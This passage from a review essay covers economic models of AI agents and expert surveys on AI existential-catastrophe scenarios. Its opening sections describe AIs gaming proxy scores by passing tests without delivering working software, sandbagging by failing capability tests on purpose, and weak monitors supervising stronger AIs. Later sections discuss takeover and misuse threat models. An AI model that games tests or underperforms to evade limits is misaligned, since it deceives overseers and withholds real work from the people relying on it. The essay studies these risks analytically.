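Π is the firm's profit, and f(b) is a "proxy score", such as credit for passing tests without delivering working software. The score rises with b, but more and more slowly. X is the total diversion by all firms' AIs. As X rises, a shared disaster that destroys part of the economy's output becomes more likely, so m(X), the share of profit that owners can expect to keep, falls. The AI diverts capacity until the next unit would reduce expected profit by as much as it adds to the score.

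Market prices limit diversion. When AIs do less useful work, firms need fewer workers and wages fall, which makes the remaining useful work more profitable. The risk of disaster encourages diversion, because it reduces the value of profit but doesn't affect the score. Expectations of heavy diversion can therefore be self-fulfilling. In one illustration, where a disaster destroys 99% of output, the same economy has equilibria with about 3%, 35% and 87% of capacity diverted, although the middle one is unstable.

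To get more realistic magnitudes, Pinter asked four language models, three times each, to suggest values for a population of software firms over one year. Their central answers, which are guesses by AI systems about AI systems, imply that AIs divert between 1.01% and 6.63% of capacity and that the probability of a shared disaster is between 0.10% and 1.33%. Pinter acknowledges that the low diversion comes mostly from an input, the language models' estimates of how much AIs would divert if there were no shared risk. Adding that risk raised diversion by at most 0.126 percentage points. The language models also supplied 36 alternative scenarios, two of which imply disaster probabilities of about 68% and 83%.

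Diverted compute looks much like the rent that Carlier and Davidson described. The owner in this model, however, knows what the AI wants and correctly predicts what it will do, but cannot control how it uses the capacity. Pinter leaves private information, the usual source of rents, to future research. The AI also accumulates nothing. When Pinter extends the model over many periods, households save and own the growing stock of AI capacity. The AI controls resources but reasons no better than its owner. The paper's reference list does not include the 2020 review, so there is no sign that Pinter was answering its call.

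Some new models still assume that the principal knows more than the agent. In *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026), the principal and the agent disagree about how the world works, and the principal knows the truth.

Bergemann and colleagues do more to address the gap in capability. Their designer does not know what an AI wants, which actions it can take or how much it knows. A capable AI can deliberately fail tests to seem weak, which researchers call sandbagging, but a weak AI cannot pretend to be capable. In one example, the right action is a number θ that the designer cannot see. The designer's payoff from action a is −(a − θ)², and the AI's is −(a − θ − b)², where b is now the AI's bias. If the right action is 5 and the bias is 2, an unrestricted AI that knows θ will choose 7.

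The designer tests the AI and then decides which actions to permit. If more capable AIs are less biased, the designer can do as well as if they had known each AI's ability and bias from the start. If more capable AIs are more biased, testing doesn't help, because a capable AI that expected tighter limits after a good result would have a reason to fail. The designer then can do no better than give every AI the same permissions. The theory doesn't establish which case is real, so AI developers would need to find out whether bias rises or falls with capability.

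In another example, a weak monitor supervises a stronger AI. The monitor cannot see the right answer, but it can see the stronger AI's bias, and it chooses how to reward that AI. Bergemann and colleagues prove that the designer can offer the monitor a menu of reward schemes that leads the stronger AI to choose the best action, even if the designer does not know the monitor's bias.

This is a real advance on models in which the principal knows everything the agent can do, but it covers only part of the gap because the designer still reasons flawlessly and has a complete list of conceivable actions. The only thing the designer doesn't know is which ones a particular AI can take. A disastrous action that nobody has thought of, like the chemical reaction in Garrett's climate example, is not on the list. The permissions also have to be enforceable, which was Carlier and Davidson's objection to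 earlier models of this kind. Because the paper is about getting AIs to behave well, it doesn't estimate how much wealth they might accumulate if they behaved badly.

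## The survey of researchers on AI catastrophe scenarios

Carlier and Davidson could not use economists' models to determine how likely any of the scenarios was. In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent an online survey on that question to 135 AI safety and governance researchers. They received 75 replies, a response rate of 56%.

Most of the newer scenarios existed only as blog posts, and the three wanted to know which ones deserved more detailed work. They also wanted to show the full range of leading researchers' views, since those views influence everyone else in the field.

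The survey went to some independent researchers and to staff at a dozen or so organisations, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the Center on Long-Term Risk, the Future of Life Institute, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, AI Impacts, Mila, the Partnership on AI and the funder Open Philanthropy. OpenAI and DeepMind were not on the list. Nearly everyone in the sample had chosen to work on the dangers or governance of AI, so the answers cannot be taken to represent AI researchers in general.

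### Five scenarios and "other"

Respondents estimated how likely each scenario was, given that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred. Someone who thinks such a catastrophe is almost impossible can still believe that it would probably come through war if it happened.

A catastrophe counted as "due to AI" if humanity could have avoided it by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. AI could be the direct cause or a necessary factor. The definition also covered futures where humanity survives but uses AI so badly that it falls permanently and drastically short of its potential.

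Three of the scenarios were the superintelligence scenario and the two parts of Christiano's *What failure looks like*. In the other two, people do the damage deliberately. In the war scenario, developments in AI worsen a conflict between humans, which ends in catastrophe through nuclear, AI-enabled or other weapons. The misuse scenario covers any other intentional misuse of AI by one or more actors. Respondents could also put probability on "other scenarios".

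The blogger Scott Alexander (2021), in *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, gave examples of how AI could lead to war or be misused. A country that gets militarily valuable AI first might attack before its rivals catch up, or the rivals might strike first because they expect this. AI might also undermine nuclear deterrence. His examples of misuse were terrorists with AI-designed bioweapons, a dictatorship that uses AI to crush dissent forever, and billionaires who become a permanent oligarchy.

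### Similar medians, different opinions

The median probability was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios and 20% for "other". The means were higher, at 15% to 18% for the named scenarios and 25% for "other".

The medians add up to somewhere between 70% and 82.5%, which is possible because medians don't have to total 100% even when each person's answers do. Suppose three people divide 100% among three scenarios, and each gives 80% to a different one and 10% to each of the other two. Every scenario then has a mean of 33.3% but a median of 10%, so the medians add up to 30%. The medians are also identical, even though no two of these people agree about which scenario is most likely.

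For every scenario in the survey, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more. But 89% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least two scenarios, and 64% did so for at least three. For the superintelligence scenario, a quarter of the answers were 5% or lower and a quarter were 20% or higher.

Clarke and colleagues measured the disagreement by the mean absolute deviation, which is the average distance between a respondent's answer and the mean. It was between 9 and 18 percentage points, depending on the scenario. For comparison, they imagined six equal camps, each certain of a different option. Every option would then have a mean of 16.7%. One sixth of respondents would be 83.3 points above it and five sixths would be 16.7 points below it, so the mean absolute deviation would be

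(1/6 × 83.3) + (5/6 × 16.7) ≈ 28 points.

This is the largest possible value for a scenario with a mean of 16.7%. The superintelligence scenario's figure was 13 points, a little under half of that. Respondents disagreed a lot but were far from forming six camps.

Some of the spread may also be guesswork. Respondents rated their confidence from 0, for answers picked at random, to 6, for the certainty people have about the odds of a fair die, and the median was 2. Two researchers who estimated 5% and 20% with that little confidence might not have disagreed much.

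Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, asked whether people who favoured one scenario tended to favour another. Clarke found only weak correlations, but pointed out that respondents had been told to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour. This may have affected the averages too, if people spend more time thinking about scenarios they already find plausible.

Adding up each respondent's answers for the three misalignment scenarios gives a median total of 50%. The researchers therefore put about as much weight on war, misuse and "other" as on the AI takeovers and gradual loss of control that dominated discussion in the field. Most of the "other" scenarios that respondents described had no public write-up.

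The survey also found that 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for the superintelligence scenario since their first year in the field. Clarke and colleagues warned against reading this as a loss of faith in the scenario's premises, because respondents might have come to think that something else would happen first.

They concluded that researchers should examine the neglected scenarios more closely and look for new ones. They acknowledged that continuing disagreement might mean such work is hard, but thought few people had tried it. The similar averages support spreading the effort more widely, but they are weaker evidence that the scenarios are about equally likely, because averaging very different and uncertain opinions can easily produce similar numbers.

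### What remains unpublished

In June 2021, Clarke and colleagues published an abbreviated version of the results and offered a fuller one on request. They said they might publish the fuller version later, but it does not appear to have come out. GovAI's page on Schuett, who now goes by Jonas Freund, features later work on risk management.

Alexander, who gives the best public account of the unpublished paper, reported that estimates of the overall risk ranged from 0.1% to 100%. People in government and policy were somewhat more worried about war and misuse, while technical researchers were more worried about failing to make AI pursue the right goals. Alexander found the graphs hard to read, but estimated the figures being compared at roughly 10% and 15%. He was surprised that respondents had not rated war and misuse further above the more speculative scenarios, since people could destroy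 the world with AI before those had a chance to happen.

The survey's median estimate of 10% covered every kind of existential catastrophe due to AI, including wars, misuse and futures in which humanity survives. Respondents assigned only about half of the conditional probability to the three misalignment scenarios. Alexander also concluded that most people in the field gave unaligned AI about a 10% chance of causing human extinction, which overstates these findings.

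### Why another survey found higher risk

Clarke posted the overall estimates separately, in a discussion of a survey that Bensinger ran in May 2021. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (2021) reports that Bensinger contacted about 117 people working on long-term AI risk and received 44 replies. In separate questions, he asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity had not done enough technical safety research, and because AI systems had not done what the people deploying them intended.

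| Question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 survey: existential catastrophe due to AI, at any time | 10% | 23% |
| 2020 survey: the same, within 50 years | 5% | 12% |
| 2020 survey: at any time, with no further safety or governance work by longtermists, effective altruists or rationalists | 25% | 32% |
| Bensinger: too little technical safety research | 20% | about 30% |
| Bensinger: AI systems not doing what their deployers intended | 30% | about 40% |

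The third row covers three overlapping communities that had supported much of the work on AI risk. The respondents evidently thought this work was very important, though many of them were judging the value of their own careers.

The median estimate in the 2020 survey was only a third of Bensinger's. It should have been higher, because the 2020 question included war and deliberate misuse, while Bensinger's second question was limited to AI systems that don't do what their deployers intended. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum ranked Bensinger's numbers about fourth highest among roughly 15 earlier estimates. Bensinger had expected even more concern, predicting that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the risk in his first question above 10%, but only 11 of the 19 relevant respondents did.

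One possible explanation is that Bensinger surveyed more pessimistic people. Five of the 27 respondents who named an employer worked at MIRI, compared with one of 43 in the 2020 survey, and those five gave a mean answer of 80% to his second question. Removing them lowers the mean from 40% to about 35%. Some respondents who named no employer might also have worked at MIRI. Removing everyone who named no employer as well leaves 22 people, with a mean of 28% and a median of 26%. MIRI's presence can therefore explain much of the gap from the 2020 survey's mean of 23%, but little of the gap from its median of 10%.

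Bensinger's survey also included people from OpenAI and DeepMind, while the 2020 survey reached more small organisations and more people outside technical research. OpenAI's respondents do not explain the higher numbers in Bensinger's survey, since their mean answer to the second question was only about 21%.

Wording probably mattered as well. Clarke suspected that some people had read "existential catastrophe" as "extinction", despite the definition, and that a future "drastically less" valuable than it could have been sounds more likely. One of Bensinger's respondents commented that they had answered 50% to the second question but would have said about 15% on a narrower reading. Another wasn't sure whether to count a future that was wonderful but could have been far better, and chose an answer in between.

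Bensinger thought the format of the 2020 survey might have lowered people's answers. In his own survey, people could write any number, whereas the 2020 respondents chose from a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%. A long run of small numbers can make a small answer seem normal. But the middle of the list's 33 options was 20%, so people drawn to the middle would have answered above the actual median. The list could still have lowered the answer of someone who would otherwise have written 40%. Settling this would require an experiment that gave similar people different versions of the question.

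### Criticisms of the survey

Several readers objected to the definition of a catastrophe due to AI. In the LessWrong comments on *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, one pointed out that it seemed to include harm from too little AI. For example, if nobody had built advanced AI by 2050 and a nuclear war that such an AI would have prevented destroyed civilisation, the war would count because humanity could have avoided it by developing AI differently.

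The survey was meant to include such cases, but its authors agreed that they should have made this clear. One of them guessed that most respondents had not thought about the issue, but one respondent recalled being unsure whether to include those catastrophes.

Another reader thought that combining the risks of too much AI with those of too little made the answers useless, since one problem might call for stopping research and the other for funding more of it. An author replied that the survey was about what might go wrong, and that somebody else could ask what to do. This is a reasonable defence of the question about scenarios, but it works less well for the overall risk estimate, which is hard to interpret if some respondents counted disasters that others left out.

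The scenarios also overlap. The authors told respondents to leave wars out of "misuse", and to leave the other two misalignment scenarios out of part 1 of *What failure looks like*, but some cases still fit more than one scenario. If a government rushes an unsafe system into service during a war and then loses control of it, the catastrophe could count as either war or misalignment. The authors listed this problem among the survey's limitations. They also regretted the label "Superintelligence", since Bostrom's book of that name describes many scenarios besides the one they meant.

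In 2023, a reader, Maxime Riche, tried to use the survey results to compare the importance of different kinds of work. He matched each scenario with a field that might prevent it and calculated that improving cooperation was about half as important as solving the hard version of AI alignment. Clarke doubted that the survey could support this comparison, because respondents were very uncertain, the scenarios overlapped, and one kind of work could affect several scenarios. Better cooperation, for example, might make both war and catastrophic misalignment less likely.

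Riche replied that uncertainty was a reason to spread resources around, not to ignore the only numbers available. That is a reasonable reply, but Clarke's third objection is harder to answer. Riche's calculation needs both the likelihood of a scenario and how much a given project would reduce it, and knowing the first is not enough to work out the second. Clarke thought comparing specific plans would be more useful.

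### Expert surveys in 2025 and 2026

More recent surveys used different questions, so they cannot directly show whether opinion has changed since 2020. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines, and resource allocation* (2026) has the most similar respondents, 59 people invited to a meeting on existential risk. In February 2026, their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%.

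Both figures are higher than in 2020, but the new question had a deadline and did not specify AI as the cause. Some respondents also thought permanent disempowerment would not necessarily be bad, in which case it would not count as an existential catastrophe.

The attendees also said where the field should direct more or less effort. Forty-three of the 59 wanted more work on people using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. The average answer on misaligned AI takeover leaned slightly towards less work, mainly because of respondents who expected AGI after 2032. The attendees may have become more worried about misuse. They may also have thought that misalignment already received a larger share of the effort, which would be compatible with believing it more likely.

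One critic complained that the organisers had invited people with similar views and given them memos promoting the risk of human takeover. An organiser agreed that the invitations were selective, but said that attendees' votes had soon determined which memos were prominent, and that many people had probably answered before reading them.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), reports on a much larger group of 272 experts. In late 2025, they rated 24 risks over several rounds and saw one another's reasons between rounds. Assuming no new efforts to reduce the risks, they gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophe by 2030 from dangerous AI capabilities, 21% from weapons and cyberattacks, 18% from the concentration of power and about 17% from misalignment. The uncertainty ranges for the first three overlap heavily, so their order means little.

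These percentages are higher than the 2020 estimates, but the threshold was far lower. A million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses counted as a catastrophe. The categories overlap, so the percentages are not shares of a total. For example, an AI that helped someone make a bioweapon could count as both a dangerous capability and a weapon. Saeri and colleagues did not estimate the chance that at least one of the catastrophes would occur.

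The answers depend heavily on the size of the disaster. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Forecasters most often expected this to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Military systems came next, and deliberate use of AI as a weapon ranked lower. For a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the median expert gave a 2% chance if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and a 10% chance if it is rapid.

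In an earlier report on the same panel, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues separated disagreement from uncertainty, which is hard to do with the 2020 survey. They found that each accounted for roughly half of the variation in forecasts. Their questions were mostly about AI progress, so the split may be different for catastrophe scenarios.

Few AI researchers in general name existential risk as their main worry. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,260 of them in mid-2024 and asked what worried them most. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11%, while 4% mentioned alignment and control and 3% named existential risk.

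The other 97% did not necessarily think existential risk negligible. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) summarises a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2% to human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI. A researcher could give such an estimate and still worry most about something more likely. O'Donovan and colleagues object that such forecasts treat researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and hide how varied their concerns are.

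Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts to find the beliefs behind these differences. He describes two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. People in the first camp tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that someone can always switch off a misbehaving AI. The camps are loose groupings, because Field counted two beliefs as linked if their correlation was as low as 0.25. Only about 10% of the people he emailed replied. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

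People who see AI as a tool can still fear its misuse. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI risk, finds that the two sides partly share a concern about human misuse. They differ over whether misuse is the real danger instead of autonomous AI, or an additional danger that makes autonomous AI worse. The 2020 survey was poorly suited to capturing this difference because respondents divided probability among scenarios for a single catastrophe, so giving more to misuse left less for the others.
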